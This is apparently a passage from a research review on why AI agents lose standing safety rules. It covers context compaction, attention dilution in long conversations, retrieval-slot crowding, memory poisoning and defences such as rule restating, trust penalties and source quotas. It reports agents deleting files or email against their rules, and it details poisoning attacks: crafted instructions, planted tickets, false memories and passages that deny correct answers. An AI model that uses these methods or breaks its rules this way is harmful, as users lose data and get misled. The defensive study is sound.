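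An attacker who could try several instructions did much better. Chen tested different wordings on three models and five soft policies, and chose the most effective wording for each model.

| Attack | DeepSeek-V4 | GLM-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk document with no instruction | 85% | 40% | 40% |
| Original fixed instruction | 95% | 55% | 0% |
| Most effective instruction for that model | 100% | 85% | 65% |

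The rates are higher than in the main experiment partly because these tests left out the hard norms. Picking the best of several noisy results also inflates the rates somewhat. Even so, Claude's increase from 0% to 65% is too large to dismiss.

Attack instructions chosen for DeepSeek-V4 or GLM-5.1 worked on the other model in at least 75% of runs, but on Claude in only 10% to 20%. An attacker who doesn't know which model writes the summaries would therefore have a harder time, though finding out may not be difficult when a product advertises the model it uses.

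### Why some agents lost the rule and did no harm

Santos-Grueiro's 90 trials produced no unsafe proposals, which seems to contradict the violation rates above. Chance can't explain the difference. The rule was missing or damaged in 20 of those trials, and the mailbox agent misbehaved in 28 of 75 sessions after losing its rule. At that rate, the chance of seeing no unsafe proposals in all 20 trials would be about one in 10,000.

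The requests that ended each test explain much of the gap.

| Test | What the agent had to do after losing the rule | Harmful result |
|---|---|---|
| Chen | Carry out the forbidden act itself | 38% of runs |
| *Lost in Context Compaction*, mailbox | Continue a task about which emails to delete | 37% of sessions |
| Santos-Grueiro | Finish ordinary work that it could complete safely | 0 of 20 trials |

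In Chen's tests, the policy was often the only reason to refuse, so an agent that had lost the policy acted sensibly in doing what the user asked. Santos-Grueiro's agents had a safe way to satisfy a neutral request, so they could still do the right thing after losing the rule.

The mailbox experiment shows that a neutral request isn't enough to keep an agent safe. Nothing in "Keep going" was forbidden, but the task was already about deleting email, and at least one summary had turned suggestions into deletions. The danger therefore depends on the summary and the request together, and on whether the easiest way to finish the task is to do what the rule prohibited.

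The three experiments also used different models, tools and rules, so the final request is the best available explanation but not a proven one. A direct test would use the same summaries, with the rule missing, and vary only the last message. For a deployed agent, the most useful version would replay summaries from real sessions with the messages users sent next.

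## When the rule is present but loses attention

A standing rule can be in a model's context word for word and still not affect what the model does. The usual explanation is that other text has drawn the model's attention away from the rule. Fact-retrieval experiments partly support this. The best experiments on standing rules show that harmless text can make agents break a rule still in their context, but those experiments did not measure attention.

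### How attention is shared

A model calculates attention in many separate units called *heads*. In each head, the softmax function turns the match scores of the earlier tokens into shares. Liu writes the share of the relevant token as:

a* = e^s* ÷ (e^s* + Σ e^sⱼ)

Here s* is the score of the relevant token, and the sum covers the scores sⱼ of all the other tokens. Because the scores are exponents, small differences in score change the weights a lot. A token that scores 10 points lower than another gets about 1/22,000 of its weight.

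In an invented example, the relevant passage is a single token with a score of 10, and dissimilar tokens have a score of 0.

| Other text in the input | Share of the relevant passage |
|---|---|
| 1,000 dissimilar tokens | 96% |
| 1,000 dissimilar tokens and one rival with a score of 9 | 71% |
| 1,000 dissimilar tokens and one rival with a score of 10 | 49% |
| 1,000 dissimilar tokens and three rivals with a score of 10 | 25% |
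| 22,000 dissimilar tokens and no rival | 50% |

One equal rival takes as much attention as about 22,000 dissimilar tokens, so a short comment that resembles a rule could draw more attention away from the rule than a very long log. Length still matters in this formula, since about 150 filler tokens would halve the passage's share if it scored only 5 points above them.

The example also keeps the scores fixed, but in a real model new text can change them, and a rule's share could even rise as the input grows. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, therefore argue only conditionally that long text increases risk. If the added text neither increases the rule's total weight before softmax divides the weights into shares nor reduces the total weight of everything else, the rule's share cannot rise. Shen and colleagues stress that "attention is not itself compliance",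 so the argument also needs a separate assumption that the minimum risk of a violation does not fall as the rule's share shrinks.

There are good reasons to doubt that last assumption. A few attention heads that give the rule a high share may be enough for the model to apply it, even if the average share falls. The model may also behave safely because of its training, whatever the rule says. The effect may also have a threshold. In one of Liu's models, performance held until the share fell to about 0.35, roughly half its value in a short text, and then dropped steeply. A system with such a threshold could pass every test and then fail after a small increase in competing text.

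### Does length or competition do the damage?

Liu hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" at a random place in a longer text and asked five small models for the code. The surrounding text was either neutral or made up of similar statements about randomly chosen nouns, and some of those statements gave a different code for the river.

With neutral text, four of the five models were right 97% to 100% of the time at lengths up to 4,000 tokens, and one of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, stayed in that range up to about 32,000. When competing statements filled the same space, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% on texts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

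Contradictions caused nearly all the damage. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the models were right 97% to 100% of the time if no statement gave a different code for the river, and 25% to 52% of the time if at least one did. Statements about other nouns made little difference, even though they had the same form as the correct statement.

However, nothing in the text marks 4821 as the correct code. With one contradictory statement, even a perfect reader would be right only half the time, and the 32,000-token texts contained about 50 on average. Accuracy was therefore low partly because the question had no clear answer. A standing rule comes from a source with authority, so the model has a reason to prefer it. Liu's result is probably a better guide to how an agent handles two conflicting notes than to how it handles a rule and a long log.

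Liu also measured the share of attention on the correct statement, using the eight heads that attended to it most in a short text. Across 126,473 trials, attention share explained 35% to 58% of the variance in loss (how much less probable the correct answer became), while text length explained 2% to 8%. Both figures use logarithms. This is a correlation, because Liu did not change the attention to see whether the answers changed. In texts without contradictions, where losses were small, attention share explained 2% to 10% of the variance, so much of its predictive power seems to come from indicating whether a text contains contradictions.

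Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, conclude instead that longer input hurts performance even when the model can retrieve what it needs. They put the facts needed for a problem at the start of the input, the question at the end and up to 30,000 tokens of filler in between. They asked the models to recite the problem to check that they could still find it. Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly at the longest length, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%.

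Accuracy also fell when the filler was only spaces. With the facts moved next to the question, Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral-7B up to 17. Commercial models were usually more robust. GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any task with spaces as filler. However, a Claude model lost 67.6 points on the multiple-choice problems.

The main dispute is over why masked filler, which the model cannot attend to, reduces accuracy. Du and colleagues found that 30,000 masked tokens reduced it by 8 to 50 points, depending on the model and task. Since the filler couldn't compete for attention, they concluded that length alone reduces accuracy. Liu repeated the test with multiple-choice questions and also found a drop, of 11 to 18 points. But in Liu's lookup task, filler reduced accuracy only when it was masked. If length were the cause, the same filler should have reduced accuracy at least as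 much when left visible. Liu instead attributes the drop to the gap in positions that masking leaves.

This is a strong objection to the masking test, but it does not explain the loss when the filler was visible spaces. Those results have a different weakness. Long runs of spaces are also unusual, and Liu found that they can do harm where ordinary neutral text does not. Liu tested visible neutral text on multiple-choice questions only up to about 4,000 tokens, so we don't know how much 30,000 tokens of ordinary, irrelevant text would harm reasoning. For simple lookups, the evidence favours Liu's view that adding neutral text does little harm, at least up to 32,000 tokens.

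Larger models also have trouble with lookups when the context is long enough. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and other models on facts from an invented encyclopedia. Their recall stayed near its ceiling up to about 64,000 to 128,000 tokens and then fell sharply. Near their limits, the models increasingly refused to answer, but they never made up a missing fact. The encyclopedia had thousands of similar entries, so competition grew with length and the test can't separate the two effects.

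None of these experiments used a standing rule, and applying a rule may be harder than finding a fact. A question about the river's code names the river, which helps the model find the right statement. But a request to finish cleaning up a repository doesn't mention the ban on deleting release artifacts, so the model has to notice that the ban is relevant.

### Prohibitions and requirements over a long session

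Gamage tested rules directly by running the scripted debugging session in 4,416 trials on 12 models. On turn 2 the model read a policy file with three requirements and five prohibitions, all about the format of its answers. On a turn between 5 and 25, the user asked for a detailed incident report, and software checked the report against all eight rules.

In the best-known result, Mistral Large 3's compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16. Over the same period, the model always included the required incident number. The table shows how often it followed six of the eight rules when no tool descriptions were added.

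| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| Never use code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| Never use headers | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| Never use the word "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| End with a set marker | 100% | 93% | 100% |

Gamage's conclusion that prohibitions decay while requirements persist is too general. The two bans that failed most were on things a model would naturally use in a long technical report. The ban on "however", which is easy to obey, held. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the bullet-point ban fell from 60% to 10%, but the model was also poor at following one requirement, ending its report with the specified marker in only 23% to 47% of trials. Gemma 4 31B followed nearly every rule at every turn.

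The pattern also reversed in a pre-registered replication on DeepSeek V4 Pro. After ten turns, the model followed prohibitions 39% of the time and never followed requirements. Designers should therefore test each important prohibition and requirement separately.

When requirements last longer, repetition may be the reason. Each answer that includes the incident number adds an example to the history for the model to copy, whereas an answer without bullet points leaves no obvious example. Gamage combines this explanation with competition for attention, but could not measure attention because the commercial services do not provide access to it.

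Added text could have the same effect as many turns of conversation. The cloud-tool descriptions increased the average input at turn 5 from about 2,600 to 12,600 tokens. At that turn, Mistral complied with the bullet-point ban 50% of the time with the descriptions and 73% without them, while Qwen complied 10% of the time with them and 60% without. By turn 25, Mistral complied 20% of the time with or without the descriptions. Across the experiment, the number of tokens predicted failures but the number of turns did not.

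Gamage points out that someone who can register tools with an agent could add such text without giving any command. Gamage ran the filler controls only on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, so it is unclear whether the text's length or its content caused the damage in Mistral and Qwen.

The test provides limited evidence about safety rules. Gamage did not test rules such as a ban on deleting files, which a model may treat as more important than a formatting rule. The tested rules were also in a file that the model read with a tool, so they may have had less influence from the start than rules in a system prompt.

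### When the rules compete with each other

Some apparent decay over a conversation happens because the number of rules grows. In *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026), the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b fell from 93% on the first turn to 40% on the tenth. But the number of active constraints also grew, and breaking one was enough to fail. A model that followed each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, would satisfy all ten rules in about 60% of answers and all 80 rules in under 2%.

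Eliav tested large sets of rules without a long history. Once there were 80 rules, none of the five models produced a single answer that satisfied all of them. Moving the rules between the system prompt and the user's message gave no consistent benefit. With 160 rules, it helped two models, harmed two and made no difference to one.

*SEQUOR* (2026) followed conversations for 50 turns and found that accuracy dropped noticeably at turns that introduced new constraints. The decline was milder in conversations where constraints did not accumulate. There, Gemini's accuracy fell by up to 12% but was still fairly good at turn 50.

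A designer can also weaken an instruction by adding other trusted instructions. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason in four steps before answering whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. With a ten-line prompt, the model correctly chose to drive in all 20 trials. When the same instruction was part of a commercial product's prompt of more than 60 lines, the model was right in none of 20 trials with one user profile and six of 20 with another.

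Jo blames other lines in the prompt, such as "Lead with specifics", for making the model answer before it had reasoned. In one case it answered "Walk" and then correctly explained why the car had to be there. This is a conflict between instructions, and the model's attention may have had little to do with it. Still, an instruction that works alone needs another test inside the full prompt.

### Larger models over longer conversations

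The larger models of 2026 mostly keep following a single rule in a short conversation. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, the models both completed the task and followed the rule in 90.9% of cases at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse than the others, at 62% overall. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) traces a claim that compliance collapses between turns 5 and 20 to an illustrative example in a blog.

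Zhu and Yuan also copied the conversation that led to each failure and asked the model to state the rule, which it did in 70 of 79 cases. They conclude that the main problem is applying the rule, not remembering it. Asking an agent what its rules are therefore may not show whether it will follow them. But the result does not exclude a loss of attention, because a question about the rule directs the model's attention to it in a way that the ordinary task does not.

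Six of the models still did well in longer conversations, with success rates of 94% at turn 12, 96% at turn 30 and 90% at turn 50. At turn 50, the models broke rules about numbers five times. Each time, the model had miscounted something in its own answer, so these failures look more like counting errors than displacement.

Shen and colleagues provide the best evidence that harmless text can displace a rule that is still in the input. They built 103 scenarios in which an agent uses tools to handle email, files, money, devices, network requests or scripts. In one, the user asks the agent to back up a data file before deleting it. The conversation then turns to subjects such as Bauhaus architecture and the literature of Kyoto, before the user asks the agent to resume the earlier task and delete the file.

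The experiment varied the length of the conversation in between, which was either short or about 6,000 tokens, and whether the final request repeated the safety condition. The table shows how often the agent completed the task unsafely.

| Model | Short history, rule not repeated | Long history, rule repeated | Long history, rule not repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
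| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8% | 0.6% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9% | 17.5% | 25.0% |

GPT-5.5's unsafe completions rose from 1.0% to 12.4% when a long history was combined with a rule that was not repeated. Neither condition caused trouble alone. The history contained no hidden command, did not contradict the rule, and, at 6,000 tokens, was far too short to fill the context window. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may do better.

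The apparent conflict with Liu's finding that neutral text does little harm may come from a difference in the final message. Liu's question mentions the fact that the model needs, but "delete the file" does not mention a backup. After a long digression, a model might also take the shorter instruction as the user's latest wish and assume that the backup no longer matters. With a short history, the same wording caused almost no failures in GPT-5.5, so the wording alone can't explain the result. But the long history both changed the subject and added tokens, and the experiment does not show which mattered.

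Given this result, repetition seems a better explanation of which instructions persist than Gamage's distinction between requirements and prohibitions. "Create a backup first" requires an action, yet agents often failed to do it. Unlike the incident number, the backup did not appear in every answer, so they had no recent examples to copy.

Even a small risk adds up if an agent faces many chances to break a rule. Shen and colleagues show that if the risk is at least ε each time, given that nothing has gone wrong so far, the chance of at least one violation in n opportunities is at least:

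1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

If an agent has a 1% risk of breaking the rule at each opportunity, the chance of at least one violation is 63% after 100 opportunities. A violation becomes certain in the long run only if the risk does not shrink too quickly. If the risk started at one half and halved each time, the agent would have a 29% chance of never breaking the rule. Counting an agent's risky actions matters because a failure rate that seems acceptable for one deletion may not be acceptable for hundreds.

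Long inputs can also affect other safety behaviour. *When Refusals Fail* found that harmless filler makes models refuse harmful requests less often in some cases and more often in others. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) found that models that screen text for harmful content miss much more of it in long inputs.

### Restating the rule

Restating a rule late in the context is the remedy with the most direct evidence. When Shen and colleagues tested long conversations, repeating the safety condition in the final request kept GPT-5.5's rate of unsafe completions at 1.0%, the same as with a short history. A user who resumes an old task should therefore repeat any condition that still applies.

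Users will sometimes forget, so Shen and colleagues also tested an automatic version. A model extracts each safety rule when the user first states it and stores it with the situations it covers. When a later request matches, the software adds the rule to that request. The table compares this method with simpler ones for Qwen3.5-4B in the long conversations.

| Method | Unsafe completions | Safe completions |
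|---|---|---|
| None | 31.1% | 47.0% |
| General reminder | 28.0% | 50.5% |
| Keyword search of the history, top three results | 16.5% | 57.5% |
| Restoring the rules that match the task | 4.3% | 76.3% |

The reminder has to state the specific rule, since a general reminder barely helped. Restoring the rule also increased the amount of work the agent completed safely, so the improvement did not come from the agent refusing more tasks.

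Restating the rule doesn't always work. Zhu and Yuan found that putting the active rule in front of the request recovered 62% of the lost compliance and used 13% more tokens. When they restated the rule after a failure, Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered fully in only 53% of cases. Restating the rule also didn't stop every unauthorised deletion in the mailbox experiment.

The software also has to keep track of rule changes. When Zhu and Yuan had it keep restating a rule that the user had replaced, the models enforced the old rule in 74% of cases. Keeping the list of rules up to date reduced this to zero. For the repository agent, the software would have to record both the maintainer's ban and the later message that lifts it, and accept such a message only from someone authorized to lift the ban.

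How often to restate a rule is less clear. Gamage recommends doing so at least every ten turns for Mistral Large 3 and every seven for Qwen 3.5, but did not test whether this works. Both figures come from the turn at which compliance with the bullet-point ban fell below 50%. A safety rule would need restating much sooner, because by that turn the agent is breaking the rule about half the time. The estimate for Mistral is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 5 to 17 turns.

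Restating rules after a fixed number of turns is a poor schedule, since one turn may add ten tokens and the next ten thousand. It makes more sense to restate the relevant rule when the agent resumes a task or is about to do something irreversible. Restating every rule at every step would use more of the window and make the rules compete with one another. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) describes a system that keeps the standing instruction explicit at each turn. In its worked example, the model using this system still broke the rule at turn 4 but followed it again at turn 10, while an ordinary model broke it both times.

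Du and colleagues tested a related method for facts. The model first recites the relevant evidence, then solves the problem from a new, shorter prompt without the filler. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, the method raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 36% to 67%. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on a different test. Before acting, an agent could similarly list the rules that apply, and Zhu and Yuan's results suggest that it would often list them correctly. But the method works only if the model finds everything relevant, and a list drawn from the whole history might include false rules from untrusted text.

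### Steering attention and ranking sources

*Attention steering* changes a model's attention weights while it runs to give a chosen passage more influence. *LongGuard* (Chen et al.) tested this on six screening models that were missing harmful passages in long inputs. Multiplying the attention on the harmful passage by 2, 4 or 8 in selected heads raised detection by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 percentage points, respectively. The same change in randomly chosen heads did not help, which is some evidence that attention plays a causal role.

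This test targeted dilution by harmless text but did not involve standing rules. The gains were small even though the experimenters knew where the harmful passage was. An agent's developer would likewise know where each rule is, because the software can record its position. But steering requires access to the model's internals, which commercial services generally do not provide. Too much steering might also make an agent apply a rule where it does not belong, so any test should measure useful work as well as violations.

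Another approach is to train models to rank sources, so that they follow the system prompt over the user and the user over tool output. This addresses a weakness seen in earlier work cited by Jo, in which GPT-4o obeyed the higher-priority instruction in only 63.8% of formatting conflicts, even when the prompt stressed the priority. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* also cites evidence that such rankings are unreliable.

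This work studies conflicts between instructions, so none of it tests displacement. Better ranking of instructions might help when untrusted text contradicts a rule, as in a version of Liu's test where one of the statements came from a trusted source. It would probably do little in the backup scenario, because the conversation about Kyoto contains no instruction that the model could rank below the rule, and the original rule and the final request both come from the user.

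## When untrusted documents take the retrieval slots

An agent with thousands of documents or memories can't give them all to the model, so it searches them and passes on the few best matches. Anyone who can add to the collection can compete for those places, and any document that is displaced never reaches the model.

### How five documents push out a report

A *top-k* search scores every document against the query and returns the k documents with the highest scores. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers from documents found this way. Keyword search, such as the widely used BM25, looks for words that the query and document share, and gives more weight to rare ones. A *dense retriever* turns texts into lists of numbers and compares those, so it can match texts with similar meanings but few shared words. *Hybrid* search merges the two kinds of ranking. With any of these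 methods, a document that repeats the question will usually rank near the top, whatever else it contains.

Suppose the repository agent searches for "Did verification succeed for release 4.2?" and receives ten documents. The vetted verification report ranks seventh. A stranger then files five support tickets that each begin with that question but then discuss something else.

| Document | Place before | Place after |
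|---|---|---|
| Five tickets that repeat the question | Not in the store | 1 to 5 |
| Release checklist | 1 | 6 |
| Build notes for release 4.2 | 5 | 10 |
| Verification report | 7 | 12, left out |

If P added documents outrank a document at rank r, it moves to rank r + P and is still retrieved only if r + P is at most k. Here, only the documents originally ranked in the top five are still retrieved. A search that ranks the right evidence first can therefore lose half its places and still return it. Raising k to 20 would retrieve the report again, but the stranger could file ten more tickets, and the extra documents would use up tokens in the context window.

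### Lost evidence, false evidence and commands

The tickets in this example cause only displacement. The agent loses the report and can't tell whether it may delete the release artifacts.

A ticket could also falsely state that verification succeeded, and the agent may believe it even if the report is retrieved too. Or the ticket could contain an injected instruction to delete the artifacts. One ticket can do all of this, so a wrong answer after an attack isn't enough to identify the cause. Adding a slot for each planted document removes displacement from the test.

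The distinction affects the choice of defence. Reserving retrieval slots for trusted documents protects the report, and a filter for commands may catch the instruction, but neither detects a false statement.

### Crowding without an attacker

Ordinary documents can also crowd out evidence. *Financial Evidence Crowding* used questions about company filings, where a passage may concern the right company but the wrong year or business segment. The supporting passage competed with 30 others for a place in the top ten. It succeeded in 73.6% of cases when the competitors contradicted a detail of the question, such as the year, and in 88.3% when they were just as similar to the question but contradicted nothing.

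In the ordinary index, supporting evidence reached the top ten for 240 of 571 questions and ranked between 11th and 100th for another 184. Deleting the contradictory passages brought evidence into the top ten for 80 of those 184. Crowding therefore kept evidence out of the top ten for about 14% of all questions, although nobody had attacked the index. The rate depends on the documents, and company filings may be unusually prone to crowding because they repeat the same tables every year.

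Recovering the evidence also improved the answers. With the same model and candidate passages, a better ordering raised accuracy from 61.7% to 70.8% on one set of financial questions and from 67.4% to 70.4% on another. Some of that gain may have come from removing wrong-year passages that would have misled the model, so the full gain is an upper estimate of the accuracy lost to displacement alone.

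### Five added documents per question

The most direct measurement of deliberate crowding comes from Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*. They took 623 queries from two public test sets, SciFact (scientific claims) and NFCorpus (medical topics). For each query, they added five documents containing the query and an appended instruction, then examined the top ten results. Their hybrid search combined BM25 with latent semantic analysis, an older method of comparing texts by meaning.

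The table reports ranking quality as nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is highest when the relevant documents come first. The last two columns give the share of queries with at least one relevant document in the top ten.

| Test set and search method | Ranking quality before | Ranking quality after | Evidence present before | Evidence present after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, keyword | 0.662 | 0.255 | 80.0% | 74.0% |
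| SciFact, hybrid | 0.465 | 0.183 | 66.3% | 54.7% |
| NFCorpus, keyword | 0.308 | 0.181 | 67.8% | 61.9% |
| NFCorpus, hybrid | 0.267 | 0.160 | 62.2% | 55.1% |

With hybrid search on SciFact, ranking quality fell by 61%, but most queries that had evidence kept it. As the worked example shows, five documents at the top push everything else down five places, which sharply lowers the ranking score, but evidence that started in the first five stays in the list. Keyword search already ranked SciFact evidence better and lost it less often. The evidence columns are the better measure of displacement, and for hybrid search on SciFact they imply a net loss of evidence for about 35 of 300 queries.

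The instruction contributed almost nothing to the drop in ranking quality. With a dense retriever on SciFact, ranking quality fell from 0.713 to 0.269 when the added documents contained only the query, and to 0.271 when they also contained an instruction. On NFCorpus, the documents were less disruptive with the instruction, with ranking quality at 0.205 compared with 0.137 without it. Filtering out commands would therefore not have stopped the added documents from crowding out others.

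An attacker can get a planted document retrieved by knowing only a few words of the query. On 162 longer SciFact queries, two randomly chosen query words were enough to put a planted document in the top ten 39.5% of the time, and four words were enough 89.5% of the time. An attacker can also target many queries at once. When Sung and colleagues added five documents for every SciFact query to the same store, planted documents took an average of 6.3 of the top ten places with hybrid search, including some written for other queries. Only 41.0% of queries still had evidence. This took 1,500 planted documents, 22% of the store, which an operator would have a fair chance of noticing.

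Sung and colleagues measured only the search results and generated no answers. Their figures show that evidence disappears from those results, but a model might still answer correctly from what remains or from its training, or decline to answer.

### Three false memories in fifteen places

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) found that false memories made an agent's answers much worse. The test used Aegis, an open-source memory system, and 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark that hides the answer to each question in a long chat history. For each question, a model wrote three short exchanges that stated a wrong answer in ordinary language. If the user had 20 Spotify playlists, for example, the false memory gave the number as 15. The search returned 15 memories, and Claude Sonnet 5 answered from them.

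The 360 false memories made up 1.2% of the store. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 30.0%.

Aegis screens each memory before storing it, but it refused none of the 360 false memories, because they contained no instructions and no odd wording. To recognise the error, a filter would need the user's actual number of playlists. In a separate test, the same screening caught 83.2% of instructions injected into tool outputs.

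Most of the drop in accuracy must have come from the false statements themselves, because the search still found evidence for nearly every question. The false memories took only three of the 15 places in the retrieved list. Karunanidhi later repeated the attack on a store where some harmless memories also carried an untrusted label. Without a defence, the search found evidence for 99.2% of questions (119 of 120), and accuracy was 31.7%. Displacement may have played a small part on questions that need several memories, because the 99.2% figure probably counts a question as covered if the search found even one of them. An experimenter could measure this effect by adding three harmless memories that repeat the question's wording.

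Adding more retrieval slots might not help either. On questions that required combining information from several sessions, accuracy in the clean store fell from 74.2% with 15 memories to 61.3% with 50, because the model counted irrelevant items that looked plausible.

### One planted passage can be enough

*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) provides further evidence that false statements don't need to displace anything. The attack is a single passage of up to 100 words that names the correct answer, calls it a common mistake and gives a wrong one. In the paper's example, the passage states that a television season has 24 episodes and claims that the correct figure, 23, comes from summaries that counted a two-part finale as one episode.

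They always included this passage and varied the number of clean passages around it. The table shows how often the model's response contained the wrong answer.

| Clean passages alongside the planted one | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 86% |
| 2 | 87% | 90% |
| 4 | 89% | 88% |
| 9 | 93% | 86% |
| 19 | 93% | 83% |

If the attack worked by crowding out evidence, 19 clean passages should have weakened it. They made almost no difference.

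Both models are small. This passage was less effective against newer models, though other passages often worked. The next table compares three attacks on the same kind of question, with one planted passage among five.

| Model | Denies the correct answer | Calls the correct answer outdated | Uses an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 89% | 77% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 82% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44% | 76% | 54% |
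| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 60% | 60% | 34% |

A model can't easily reject a claim that its knowledge is out of date, because retrieval exists to correct outdated knowledge. The rates may be somewhat too high, because the scoring counted every response that contained the wrong answer, including those that mentioned it only to reject it.

Citations don't reliably show which source led to a wrong answer. *CiteShade* (Guo, 2026) changed one source and left the correct evidence in the context. Wrong answers rose from 1% to 68%, and the model often credited them to a trusted source that didn't support them. Deleting sources one at a time showed that the attacker's source was the real influence in every case measured. Investigators should run this deletion test rather than rely on the citation.

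Attackers can also replace every trusted document with ones that make false claims. In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) planted ten documents per question, which took all ten retrieval slots. The model then repeated the planted claim for 88% of questions. The study didn't test filling the ten slots with harmless text, so we can't tell how much the missing evidence contributed. It may have contributed little, since one planted passage among twenty worked about as well against other small models. But filling every slot also helps an attacker by defeating defences that compare sources with one another.

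### Why a score penalty is too weak or too strong

An obvious defence is to rank untrusted documents lower. Aegis does this by adding a trust term to each memory's score:

score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust + other terms

Trust is 0.7 for the user's own conversation and 0 for untrusted content. If the other terms are equal, an untrusted memory outranks a trusted one when its lead in similarity is greater than:

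0.7 × w_t ÷ w_s

With the weights that Aegis shipped, 0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity, a false memory needed a similarity lead of 0.175 to outrank the genuine evidence. The false memories led by 0.32 because they reused the question's wording. The trust penalty was too small to stop them from ranking higher, and accuracy was 31.7% with it and 30.0% without it.

Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.35 and 0.45, which raised the required lead to 0.544. This put the genuine evidence above the false memories, but an untrusted memory now needed the same lead over every trusted memory, even irrelevant ones. Similarity can't exceed 1, so an untrusted memory could never outrank a trusted one with a similarity of 0.46 or more. Once 15 trusted memories reach that level, they fill the list and no untrusted memory can enter, however relevant.

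| What carried the untrusted label | Trust weight | Accuracy | Questions with evidence retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| False memories only | None | 30.0% | Not reported |
| False memories only | 0.15 | 31.7% | Not reported |
| False memories only | 0.35 | 47.5% | Not reported |
| False memories and 19% of the store, all of it irrelevant | None | 31.7% | 99.2% |
| False memories and 19% of the store, all of it irrelevant | 0.35 | 70.0% | 99.2% |
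| The genuine evidence, with no false memories | None | 85.8% | 99.2% |
| The genuine evidence, with no false memories | 0.35 | 4.2% | 0% |

The 70.0% is partly due to the penalty also removing a lot of irrelevant conversation from that store, which made the questions easier. In the last row, nobody attacked the system, but the evidence had arrived through an untrusted channel, so the defence hid all of it. The model mostly declined to answer, which is better than giving wrong answers, but the memory was useless. Karunanidhi expects the loss to be proportional, so a store with a tenth of its evidence in untrusted memories would lose about a tenth of its answerable questions.

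A weight between the two settings must require a lead greater than 0.32, to stop the attacker, but smaller than the lead that honest untrusted evidence has over ordinary trusted memories. Suppose a useful web page has a similarity of 0.7 and 15 trusted but irrelevant memories have 0.4. The page leads by only 0.3, so any penalty that stops the attacker also excludes the page.

Karunanidhi concludes that no setting is usable, but tested only two weights. A store in which relevant memories stand out more clearly might have a workable setting between those two weights. That setting would probably not last, since the false memories came from a single untuned attempt, and a more careful attacker could write ones that score higher.

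The penalty may also exclude harmless untrusted text more than an attacker's text. At the stronger setting, false memories still held 8.8% of the places in the first store, or about 1.3 of 15, while harmless untrusted memories in the second store held none. Unlike the harmless memories, the false ones were written to resemble the question.

Multiplying the score by a trust factor has similar problems. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) multiplied similarity by 0.95 for peer-reviewed sources and 0.30 for AI-generated ones, so an AI-generated document needed more than three times the similarity of a peer-reviewed one to outrank it. The share of misleading documents in the top five still fell only from 32% to 28%, and it rose on two of the ten queries. The test was very small, with 120 documents in the store.

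### Reserving places by source

Karunanidhi instead proposes a quota, which would limit how many retrieval slots untrusted documents can take but leave their scores unchanged. The search would rank trusted and untrusted documents separately and fill each group's share of the slots from its own list.

If untrusted documents can fill at most three of ten places, the seven best trusted matches get in no matter how many tickets a stranger files. In general, with k places and a cap of c, untrusted documents cannot displace the top k − c trusted ones. The repository agent would keep its verification report. An honest untrusted document could also get in if it was among the three best untrusted matches, so the total exclusion in the last row of the table would not occur.

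A quota has limits of its own:

- Untrusted documents still compete with one another. Three planted tickets could fill the untrusted share and push out an honest bug report.
- Some tasks depend on untrusted sources. An agent researching a topic on the web may need nearly all its places for them, so the cap should vary with the task.
- A cap doesn't stop a false statement that gets in. The false memories in Karunanidhi's test took three of 15 places, so a cap of three would have changed nothing.

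Lower caps on untrusted documents might reduce false belief. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that screens documents, reranks them by trust and compares answers from three models. The system gave the attacker's answer to 13% of questions when one of five documents was planted, and to 42% when two were. Its later checks stopped working when planted documents reached a share of 21% to 56%, depending on the store, so a cap that suits one store may be too high for another. Any cap above zero may offer only limited protection, since one passage in twenty was enough to mislead small models in DenialRAG.

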